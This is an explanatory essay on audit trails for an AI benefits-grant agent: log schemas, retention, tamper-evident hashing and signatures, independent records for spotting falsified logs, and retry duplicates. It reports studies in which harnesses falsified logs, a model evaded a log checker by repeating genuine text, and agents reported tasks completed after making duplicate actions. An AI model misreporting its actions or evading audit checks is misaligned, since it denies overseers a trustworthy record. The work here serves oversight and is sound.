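| Time | 16 June 2026, 11:40:07, with time zone | When did the office decide? |
| Actor | Caseworker 117, personal login | Who made the decision? |
| Model and prompt version | Exact version of the model that replied; office instructions, version 14 | What produced the proposal? |
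| Configuration | Randomness setting 0; two tools available; rules, version 9 | Which settings and rules applied? |
| Inputs | Application form, with a reference to the stored copy | What did the household tell the office? |
| Retrieved documents | Payslip of 28 February; bank statement for May; search for earlier grants, no answer after 10 seconds | What evidence did the model have, and what was missing? |
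| Output | Request to pay 400 euros, with the full account number | What did the model propose? |
| Checkpoint decision | Refer: payslip more than three months old | What did the rule check decide, and why? |
| Approval | 400 euros to this account; case opened at 11:38:50 | What did she approve, and how long was the case open? |
| Causing event | Entry 4, the referral at 09:03 | What led to this step? |

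The audit office could now see that the search had failed and the office had paid anyway. It could check caseworker 117 against the list of authorised staff. It would also know that she had the case open for 77 seconds, though not what she did in that time.

An office may request a model by its general name, while the company runs a dated version. The office should log the version that replied, because a test on a later version might give a different result.

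Each entry must record the event that caused it, because the order of entries doesn't reliably show which event led to another. Hundreds of entries from other cases may lie between the referral and the approval. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connections. If every entry records its cause, she can follow the entries back from the payment to the application. Each of the two payment attempts also needs its own entry, with a shared identifier that links both to one intended payment.

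### Two existing schemas

A schema is an agreed list of fields, with a name and a format for each. If the office and its suppliers use the same schema, an investigator doesn't have to translate between their logs. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose has a different purpose from the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that programs emit about their own operation.

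Ojewale and colleagues record events from a model's training and evaluation through its release and later changes. Every event has an identifier, a time, an actor, a type and a field for details, plus identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. They also record people's decisions as events. The entry for an approval, a waiver of a normal control or a formal statement (about licensing, for instance) includes the responsible person, the reasons, the scope and any conditions. A sector can add its own requirements, such as an approval before any deployment.

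OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* instead describe spans, each of which records one operation in a run, such as a call to a model or the execution of a tool. A span's fields include the model requested, the model that replied, the settings, the type of any error and the amount of text processed. In the version from before the conventions' recent move, software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer chooses to include them, and a tool call's arguments and results are also optional. An office that uses standard tracing software with its default settings may therefore have a record that the agent called the payment tool, but not of the amount or the account.

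| | Ojewale and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | An event in a model's life | One operation in a run |
| Tool calls | No event type of their own | Name and call identifier; arguments and results optional |
| Inputs and outputs | Hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs | Left out by default |
| Approvals | Datasets, releases, exceptions | No field |
| Detection of later changes | Hashes that link the entries | No field |

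Nian and colleagues object that the audit trail covers a model's life cycle but not the tool calls, retries and delegated tasks of a running agent. This accurately describes the trail's event types, but its details field is free-form and its demonstration software lets programmers write their own events.

Neither schema has a built-in way to record the caseworker's approval. The audit trail's approvals are for decisions such as releasing a model, not for paying one household. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of fields for AI systems has none for an approval or an approver. The office can add an approval event to either schema, but it would have to know that it needs one.

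The OpenTelemetry conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. Older software should keep its previous format by default, so two components in one system may use different names for the same fact. An investigator who searches only for the new name will miss entries under the old one, so each entry should include the version of the schema it follows.

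### Sampling, cost and missing events

Busy systems produce so many traces that operators often keep only a sample. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but if the office keeps one run in ten, there is a 90% chance that it discarded the disputed one. Software may also decide which traces to keep before anyone knows how the run will turn out. OpenTelemetry lists fields that should be available for this decision at the start of a model call, including the operation, the provider and the model requested. None of these fields shows which household will complain three months later. The office could sample its performance data and still keep the audit entries for every application, including refusals.

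Storage space is a larger obstacle for the text itself. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each call, so a log of complete inputs repeats most of its contents. If each of six calls adds 2,000 words, the final conversation has 12,000 words, but the six logged inputs have 42,000 in total. The office can reduce this repetition by storing each message once and listing which messages the model received at each call.

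Logging software can also shorten long messages to fit the limits of the log store. The harness may have removed or summarised earlier material before the model saw it. In that case, a log of the full conversation is misleading because it contains facts the model never received. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. For example, an agent that reduces an earlier decision to "household has received help before" loses the date it needs to apply the twelve-month rule. The log should contain the summary the model read, with a reference to the original.

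Some events are missing because nobody wrote the code to log them. OpenTelemetry advises developers to add logging by hand for tool calls that automatic logging doesn't cover, including calls to many tools in an organisation's own code. The office's archive search could easily be one of these tools.

Organisations don't always notice such gaps. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who take three days to report that they can't find a log or never stored it. Some discover they weren't logging events they thought they were. Her cases concern employees' unapproved use of AI, and she gives no figures, but the same mistake is possible with an approved system. The office could check by running a test application and comparing the log with everything the test should have triggered.

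### Telling "did not occur" from "was not recorded"

The original log records no search for earlier grants. The harness may never have searched, which would mean someone left the search out of the design. It may have searched and found nothing, which would suggest a fault in the archive. Or the search may have failed, which would leave the question of why the harness carried on. Different people would be responsible in each case.

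Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage doesn't resolve this ambiguity, and suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. A search that began but never finished would then leave a start marker with no matching end marker. But if no programmer added markers for the search, its absence from the log still doesn't show whether it ran.

A mandatory field can close this gap for the questions that matter most. The office could require every grant decision to record the search for earlier grants as "found", "none found", "failed" or "not attempted". The rule check could then reject any decision that leaves the field empty. A "none found" entry should also include the archive searched and the dates covered, because a search of the current year's files could miss a grant from last autumn.

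Some gaps will remain. Nian and colleagues suggest that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens when logs are missing. Their example answer to the sixth question is that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence. The office could at least use such an answer from a supplier to decide which records to keep elsewhere.

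### Data minimisation and erasure

The complete bank statement may show pharmacy purchases, donations to a church and payments to a divorce lawyer, but the rule check needs only the household's income. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must limit personal data to what it needs for its purpose and must not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

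This principle partly fits the proposition about missing fields, because the fields needed to check the office's rules are also the ones the office can most easily justify keeping. For the income rule, the office could log the income, the dates of the documents and a reference to the case file, and leave out the rest of the statement. The audit office could then check the calculation without reading about the divorce.

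The conflict is harder to resolve for questions the office didn't foresee. If someone later suspects that the model refused more applicants with foreign names, investigators will need the names, or something that stands in for them, and the original text the model read. If the office had removed both to protect the applicants' privacy, investigators would have no way to show that it discriminated against them. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on log design but don't claim to know which protections leave enough evidence for an audit. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about an event in preference to its full text, redacting what remains, and keeping a record of who reads the log.

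The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions that include data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The household probably couldn't make the office erase the proof that it paid 400 euros. It might have a better case for erasing the full bank statement once the time for appeals has passed.

When the office must erase something, it has to find every copy. Ding and colleagues describe deletion requests that reach only part of an agent's stored information, and deleted records whose contents survive in material derived from them. At the benefits office, copies of the bank statement could remain in the trace, a backup, the agent's memory and the model company's systems.

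### Hashes in place of text

One apparent solution is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. If the log holds a hash of the payslip and the case file holds the payslip, an investigator can confirm that the file contains the document the harness processed, and the log itself doesn't reveal the household's wages.

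This works while the payslip exists. Once the office deletes it, nobody can recover the income from the hash, and the income rule becomes undecidable. The household could still produce its own copy, and a matching hash would show that it was the same document. But the copy has to match exactly, so a scan of the same payslip would give a different hash.

A hash may not hide the original text. There are only about 36,500 dates of birth in a century, so a laptop can hash them all in a moment and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the office keeps that value secret and separate from the log. Destroying the value later also makes it much harder to connect the hash to the original.

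Whether data is legally personal depends on whether someone can still link it to a person. A hash next to a case number is personal data for the office, because the office can look up the case. For an outside recipient with no access to the case register, the answer is less clear and depends on what that recipient could reasonably find out. Hashing reduces what a leaked log would reveal, but the office still has to justify keeping the hash and decide when to delete it.

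Keeping the text outside the log makes erasure easier. The office can delete the bank statement from a separate store and leave the log entry in place, with its reference and a note of when the office erased the document. Removing the entry itself could look like tampering, particularly if hashes link each entry to the next.

### Retention clocks

Each record of the run has its own deletion date. The harness may keep debugging data for two weeks and audit entries for several years, while the document store follows the office's rules for case files. The audit office can then be left with a log entry that refers to a deleted document. Some laws set minimum periods for certain records, but the office still has to make sure that related records are all kept for as long as it needs to use them together.

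The model company decides how long it keeps its own copy. The period can vary with the product, the settings and the contract, so a figure for the company's consumer chat service may not apply to the office. Suppose the office's contract provides for deletion after 30 days, and the audit office arrives three months after a response was produced. The office can give the company the response's exact identifier, but the company will no longer have the matching record. If the office wants the text the model received and produced to be available to the auditors, it has to store its own copy from the start.

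A complaint should stop the deletion of every record connected with the case. Wityak includes preserving logs before new entries overwrite them among her first steps after an incident, and she says firewall records of connections to AI services are often among the first to disappear. If the household disputes the payment within the first 30 days, the office can still ask the model company to keep its entry, but only if whoever opens the complaint knows that the entry exists.

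## How to tell whether a log is true

Even if every record of the hardship grant survives until the audit, an intruder, a caseworker or a manager may have changed one of them. Engineers can protect a log against later changes in several ways, but each works against only some of these people. A harness can also write a false entry in the first place, which needs a different remedy.

### Append-only storage

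The simplest protection is a store that accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a store in an ordinary database for *Hearsay*, a study of whether outsiders can check the records of AI agents. The programs that write to it have permission only to add rows, and the database rejects any command to update or delete a row.

Append-only storage stops the harness, and anyone who has only the harness's permissions, from changing earlier entries. It doesn't stop the benefits office's IT department, which owns the database and can switch the append-only rule off, change an entry and switch the rule on again. Nian and colleagues put append-only storage at level 1 on their 0-to-3 scale for evidence integrity.

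### The hash chain

Level 2 is the hash chain. It relies on a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or fingerprint. Each fingerprint in the chain covers an entry and also the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the fingerprint that the log stores beside the entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, *h*₀. The table shows three entries from the grant, with invented four-character fingerprints. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters.

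| *i* | Entry | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes 117 to 104 in entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:03, rule check refers the case | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:40, caseworker 117 approves | b940 | 51a8 |
| 3 | 11:41, payment component sends 400 euros | 2fd3 | e06b |

If caseworker 117 gets into the log store and replaces her number with that of colleague 104, an auditor can find the change by recomputing the chain. *H*(7c1e, *e*₂) now gives 51a8, but the log contains b940. If the caseworker replaces b940 with 51a8, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because *H*(51a8, *e*₃) gives e06b and the log still contains 2fd3. She then has to replace that fingerprint and every later one.

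A laptop can recompute the fingerprints quickly, since the hash function is public, and afterwards the altered log is as consistent as the original. Her change can be detected only if someone outside her control has the original log's latest fingerprint, called the head of the chain. If the office emails the head to the audit office every evening, nobody at the benefits office can later change an entry from that day or earlier without causing a mismatch.

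Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. The original log has a fourth entry, a second payment instruction at 11:42. Someone who wants to hide it can delete it, and the fingerprints of the first three entries will still be correct because none of them depends on a later entry. The shortened chain passes every test an auditor can run on the chain alone. She needs an outside anchor, such as a copy of the longer chain's head in the audit office's inbox, to know that the log was once longer.

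*Agent Flight Recorder* measured these weaknesses by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial entries. A hash chain alone revealed the change at nine of the positions. It missed the change to the last entry because, in this design, each entry's fingerprint is stored in the next entry, and the last entry has none after it. The hash chain also failed to reveal any of ten forged logs that branched off from the real one and continued with correct fingerprints.

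### Signatures and keys that change

A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a secret key. Only the holder can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nian and colleagues put signed records at level 3, the top of their scale, because a third party can check them without relying on the system that produced them. The Aegis checkpoint signs and chains its records during its brief check on each tool call, so speed is not an obstacle.

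A signature shows that someone with the key vouched for the exact text, so an outsider without the key can't change an entry and produce a valid signature for it. If the audit office keeps a signed copy, the benefits office can't later disown that version. But if the benefits office has never given anyone a copy, it can change an entry and sign the new version with the same key.

If the key never changes, an intruder who takes over the harness at noon can rewrite the morning's entries and sign them again with the key stored there. Bellare and Yee, in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), and Schneier and Kelsey, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), addressed this by changing the key as the log grows. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After each entry, the logging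 machine uses a one-way function to compute a new key from the old one, then destroys the old one. The intruder gets the noon key but can't work out earlier keys from it. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first one to check every entry.

This method protects the morning's entries from someone who breaks in at noon. It can't guarantee the truth of anything the machine writes after the break-in, a limit that *Agent Flight Recorder* also accepts. It offers little protection against the office's management, who controlled the machine from the start and could have kept a copy of every key.

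### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the head of a hash chain, an auditor also needs every later entry, and these concern other households. A Merkle tree lets her check the entry without seeing the others. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that the approval at 11:40 is in the tree, the office gives the auditor the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. She combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the root she already has.

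Each level has half as many fingerprints as the one below. A million entries need about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof consists of about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), showed how a log built this way can also give a short proof that today's version contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept yesterday's root can therefore check, without downloading the log, whether an office rewrote its history.

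*Agent Flight Recorder* uses the tree to limit what an auditor sees. It encrypts each entry's content with a separate key, so the office can release the keys to three entries out of a thousand and prove that all three belong to the log. The designers acknowledge that this limit depends on cooperation. If a court orders the office to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read the entire batch.

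A proof of membership is reliable only if the root it is checked against is trustworthy. An office could keep two versions of its log, each with a valid tree, and show one root to the audit office and the other to a court.

### Outside timestamps and public anchors

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service that could prove when a document existed without reading it. The client sends the document's hash, and the service returns a signed certificate with the time. To keep a dishonest service from backdating certificates, the design links each one to earlier ones, so a backdated certificate wouldn't fit into the sequence.

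If the benefits office has the head of its log stamped at 17:00, the audit office knows that the log existed in that form by 17:00. Even management can't change an entry later and get a stamp with the old time. But management could have invented the entry at 16:55, or the office could keep two different logs and have both stamped.

*Agent Flight Recorder* deals with the second log by publishing the log's fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. It groups entries into batches, combines each batch's root with the previous batch's result, and publishes the new 32-byte result. None of the log's content leaves the office. If the office publishes two different values for the same batch under its own identity, anyone can see the conflict. In the paper's tests, comparison with the published values exposed all ten forged branches that the hash chain had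 missed.

Publishing entries in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed prices. The office can still alter entries that it hasn't yet published. At one entry a second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes, but at 400 entries in an eight-hour day, it takes about two hours.

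The designers recommend a public blockchain only where the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral keeper. For the benefits office, the audit office is an obvious choice and can store a daily fingerprint for free. A blockchain makes more sense among the benefits office's three suppliers if they are in different countries and none accepts another's records.

### Committing to a rule in advance

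An organisation can use the same methods to fix a rule before it makes any decisions. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed this for public bodies in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The benefits office would hash its rules together with a long random number and publish the result, known as a commitment. The rules stay secret until the office reveals the text and the number, perhaps to a court, which recomputes the hash to check that it matches. The office can't substitute a different text, because it would need one with the same hash. If it committed to version 9 of its rules on 1 June, it can't claim in September that version 9 allowed payslips up to six months old when it didn't.

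Kroll and colleagues combined commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The office could use such a proof to show an applicant that the committed rule leads to her decision, without disclosing the rule or anyone else's data. This would protect her against an official who makes up a special rule for her case.

A proof of the calculation would not have prevented the wrong payment. If a failed search enters the calculation as "no earlier grant", the proof will be valid and the household will still be paid twice. The model is also harder to include in a proof than the rule check. The office can commit to its written instructions for the model, but the model company would have to commit to the trained network, because the office has never had a copy to hash.

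### Valid fingerprints on false records

All these methods compare a log, or a rule, with an earlier version of itself. They show that an entry has not changed since the harness wrote it or the office sealed it, but not that the entry was true or that the harness left nothing out. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder never reaches the log.

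Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs because aider computed each hash from whatever it had written.

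A harness can also produce a misleading record without anyone's interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The record it saves contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with the model GPT-5.5, and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. In total, the records lacked 37 of the 412 calls the model sent.

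SWE-agent discarded the refused calls, so these gaps mostly concern attempts, not completed actions. An auditor may still need to know about attempts. If the benefits office's model had requested two payments in one reply, and the harness had refused that reply and then accepted a request for one payment, the log would show an orderly run with a single request.

The gaps also depended on the model. SWE-agent's records were misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4. An office that changes its model but keeps the same harness may therefore get a less complete log without noticing. Other harnesses did much better. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all from SWE-agent.

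### What agent frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for programming, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other 13 kept no such log.

A language model examined the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People checked some of the study's other findings about the frameworks but not this one. The sample also leaves out products without public source code, so the result doesn't settle what a supplier's closed harness for a benefits office would keep.

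Nian and colleagues' scale measures how hard it is to change a record later, so a harness that signs its own hash-chained log reaches level 3. The same log would fail Dai and colleagues' stricter audit, which tests whether anyone else can confirm the record, because the harness wrote everything there is to check. An office that reports "level 3" to an auditor has therefore not shown that anyone else can confirm its log.

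### Careful readers

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false log. Five harnesses carried out fourteen short programming tasks, eight modelled on real failures and six from an established test set. Three language models then read the records and had to say what had gone wrong.

Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault in 91% of the runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. Given only the finished program code, none of them identified it in more than 17%. The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Claude classified 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 69% passed a mechanical check. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. The check was lenient because it also counted tool results that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the citations led to material from outside the harness.

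For the main test, the researchers copied 115 records and altered each copy by removing, rewriting or inventing one item. They kept improving the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers then saw one version at a time. Twenty people also took part, and the researchers counted the majority verdict of three people on each version.

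| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Claude's result is the best of these, but it would be of little use for screening. If 100 of 10,000 records were false, Claude would flag about 49 of them, along with about 500 honest records. Gemini caught more alterations mainly because it flagged records indiscriminately. These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones would presumably be easier to catch.

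Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked whether the aider records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones, which is worse than guessing. The invented sentence about passing tests was easier to notice, and Claude flagged all 14 records that contained it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An investigator who doesn't already suspect the log may make the same mistake.

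### Comparing the log with an independent record

A harness has to communicate with the model and start programs on a computer, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues made an independent record of a run by placing recorders at both points, outside the harness's control. One was a relay that copied every request to the model and every reply. The other recorded each program that started and each file that changed.

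A program then compares this independent record with the harness's log in both directions. Anything in the record but not in the log was omitted, and any log entry with no counterpart in the record was invented or rewritten. Both directions are necessary because a log that omits nothing may still contain an invented approval, and a log whose entries are all true may still leave out a search.

For the hardship grant, the archive's server could provide part of the independent record. If the server received a query about the household at 09:03 that is missing from the harness's log, the harness left out the search. The log also contains an approval by caseworker 117 at 11:40. If the login service shows that she signed out at 11:15, either someone else used her name or the approval never took place.

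The comparison program needs rules for each harness's log format, and some exemptions. For example, a harness may stop before it sends the result of its last command back to the model, so the result appears in the log but not in the model traffic. Without an exemption, the program would report that result as fabricated. A test of the program is fairest when the researchers choose the exemptions before they see the records.

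| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged as containing inventions or rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with those added later |

The single false alarm in the last row is weak evidence of how the method would do on new records, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records in that row. The first row is much better evidence. None of its 84 clean records led to a false alarm, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be about 3.5%. The search for omissions reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls. The rules were also strict enough to detect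 mismatches, since the program flagged every clean record that it compared with the independent record of a different task.

The second row includes a correction. The researchers' preregistered program couldn't read one harness's database export properly and found only 3 of the 8 omissions in it. The program found all 8 once the export was decoded.

By contrast, giving the language models the independent record hardly changed how often they named the fault. The benefit comes from the mechanical comparison, so an office that only gives its auditor a second log to read is unlikely to gain much.

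### Attacks on the comparison

Dai and colleagues then had a language model try to defeat the comparison by making one false addition to each of 100 records. The model had access to the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the independent record. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated genuine text succeeded, because the program checked only whether the text had occurred, not how often. At the benefits office, an approval copied from an earlier step could pass in the same way. A one-line repair made before the second round stopped all 19 repetitions in that round, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

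A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the copy of the model traffic also contained the false result. But the recorder on the computer showed that the test program had ended with an error. This revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 runs without falsification.

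If a model searches an archive for earlier grants and the archive doesn't respond, the harness may still return "no earlier grants found". The harness's log and the model company's copy will then match, but both will be wrong. Only the archive's own log can show that the search failed.

### The operator and the model company

In most of these tests, the researchers assumed that the operator, meaning whoever runs the recorders, was honest. An operator who controls the independent record can rewrite it to match a false log. At the benefits office, the operator would be the IT department, whose staff can also edit the original log. The independent record would help protect against false logs from the harness supplier, but it would do little against falsification by the office itself unless the office sent the head of that record to an outsider.

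An auditor can also compare a log with the model company's own copies of the calls, if the company kept them. For the 84 runs in the first row, Dai and colleagues retrieved the company's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched theirs exactly. For the two later harnesses, they retrieved copies of only 426 of 584 calls. They collected the copies for the 84 runs within a day, but an auditor usually arrives much later. If the model company is a party to the dispute, a match between its copy and the office's would be strong evidence, since the two have little reason to falsify their records in the same way, but a mismatch wouldn't show which of them had changed its records.

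Running the recorders adds little overhead. The relay added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. The independent record took up 2.78 times as much space as the harness's own record, but most of that space held repeated copies that better storage could avoid.

How well the method would work outside programming is less certain. Each task lasted at most seven minutes, and one team operated everything and wrote both the alterations and the program that looked for them. The team did publish its predictions in advance and report the ones that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. But a benefits case can stay open for weeks, and some of its most important events, such as the caseworker's approval, leave no trace in the model traffic. To check the approval, the audit office would need a record from the system where she clicked "approve", kept by someone who could not edit the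 harness's log.

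## Retries and actions carried out twice

At 11:41, the payment component has sent its instruction and received no answer. The bank's records can show later whether 400 euros left the office's account once or twice, but for now three things could have happened, and nobody at the office can tell which.

| What happened to the first instruction | Paid by 11:42 | Paid in the end if the office sends it again |
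|---|---|---|
| It never reached the bank | Nothing | 400 euros |
| The bank paid, but its confirmation got lost | 400 euros | 800 euros |
| It is still waiting in the bank's queue | Nothing | 800 euros |

A blind retry, which repeats the instruction without checking what happened to the first, gives the right result in only one of these cases, when the first instruction never arrived. Giving up works in the other two, but in that case the household gets no grant.

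Under the policy engineers call at-most-once, the payment component sends each instruction only once, so the household gets 400 euros or nothing. Under at-least-once, it repeats the instruction until the bank confirms, so the household gets 400 euros or more. The office wants exactly-once, where the payment takes effect one time even if messages get lost. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that agent frameworks typically ignore the problem by assuming that a tool call either succeeds or fails and that the response shows which.

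### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a household's address is idempotent, but paying 400 euros into its bank account isn't. An idempotency key makes the payment idempotent too. The payment component creates the key before its first attempt, and the bank stores it with the result. If another instruction arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result without paying again.

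The key has to stay the same across attempts at one payment and differ between payments. Mansoor and colleagues hash the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and the time, rounded to an interval. If the office rounded the time down to the hour and recomputed the key for every attempt, an attempt at 11:59 and a retry at 12:01 would have different keys, and the bank would pay twice. The same would happen if the model reworded the payment reference between attempts. A key based on the case number is safer, as long as each case leads to only one grant.

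The bank must also still have the key on record when the retry arrives. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes key expiry among the things a program must check before it retries. If the bank keeps keys for 24 hours and an instruction gets no answer on Friday afternoon, a retry on Monday could pay the household a second time.

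A key would not have prevented the office's other mistake, because the grant that the household received in the spring belonged to a different case and would have had a different key. The bank can recognise a repeated instruction, but it doesn't know the twelve-month rule.

### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents cope with missing answers. It uses a sandbox called LIMBO, which has six simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, databases and software releases. A typical task is to charge two or three customers for an invoice and then notify the finance department. LIMBO makes one chosen request go wrong, and a ledger that the agent can't see records every action that took effect. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, a minimal harness and three production harnesses.

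The rate of duplicates depended heavily on the type of fault. The table shows the results with the minimal harness and excludes GPT-4.1, an older model that did not complete all its runs.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its answer got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
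| The request is still in flight and takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% for each |

These are rates among runs in which Li had caused a fault, so they don't show how often agents make double payments in ordinary use. The 74% also depends mostly on the simulated services. It would be lower if more of them had accepted keys. An agent that sees an ordinary success has no reason to do anything differently, and eight of the nine models had almost the same rate.

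The frontier models did well with lost answers because they usually checked before acting again. After a timeout, they queried the service, found that the action had taken effect, and did not repeat it. This check failed when the original request was still in flight. In one published run, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted a release announcement and got a timeout. It checked the list of posts, did not find the announcement, and submitted it again. It reported the task as completed, and then the original post appeared.

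Waiting didn't help either, at least the way the agents did it. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before repeating a request still in flight produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings lag behind events. They waited long enough for the listing to show a request that had already taken effect, but their own requests had not yet taken effect.

Agents did better when they had no way to check. They duplicated 13% of such requests, against 28% with an up-to-date listing and 31% with a delayed one. Without a listing, the frontier models asked a human operator for help in 87% of the faulty runs. The comparison makes working without a listing look slightly better than it should, because only one simulated platform lacked a listing, and the simulated operator always knew the truth and answered in 15 minutes, whereas staff at the benefits office would have to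 phone the bank. Still, the results suggest that an office shouldn't assume that giving its agent a delayed bank feed makes retries safe.

The agents in these tests were also told to carry out every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a query could have resolved, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight. For the resolvable faults, the increase was mostly among the weaker models, though the frontier models' rate also rose from 4% to 7%. An office whose instructions only say "pay approved grants" should expect results closer to the higher figures.

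Agents rarely reported what had gone wrong. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, the agent marked the task as completed in its final report, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, although the report had a field for this. An office that stored these reports as its audit log would record most of its double payments as completed tasks.

### Why checking first isn't enough

Li proves that an agent can't solve the problem of requests in flight by checking more carefully. Suppose that whenever the first instruction is lost, the agent finishes its task within a time *T* after the timeout. To do this, it must send a second instruction within that time. If the first instruction is instead delayed, and takes effect after a delay *δ* longer than *T*, everything the agent can observe before sending the second instruction is the same as if the first had been lost. It therefore sends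 the second instruction in this case too, the original then takes effect, and the household receives 800 euros. Li also allows for the lag *λ* before an action appears in the service's listing, and states the condition as *δ* > *T* + *λ*.

The proof assumes that the service doesn't accept keys, that the agent acts only on what it can observe, and that it always completes the task when the instruction got lost. Without the last assumption, an agent can avoid paying twice by leaving the payment unfinished and reporting the uncertainty. Some models did this more than others. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of the requests in flight, and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. In one of its published runs, Astra didn't resend the unanswered post, finished the rest of the task and ended with a single post.

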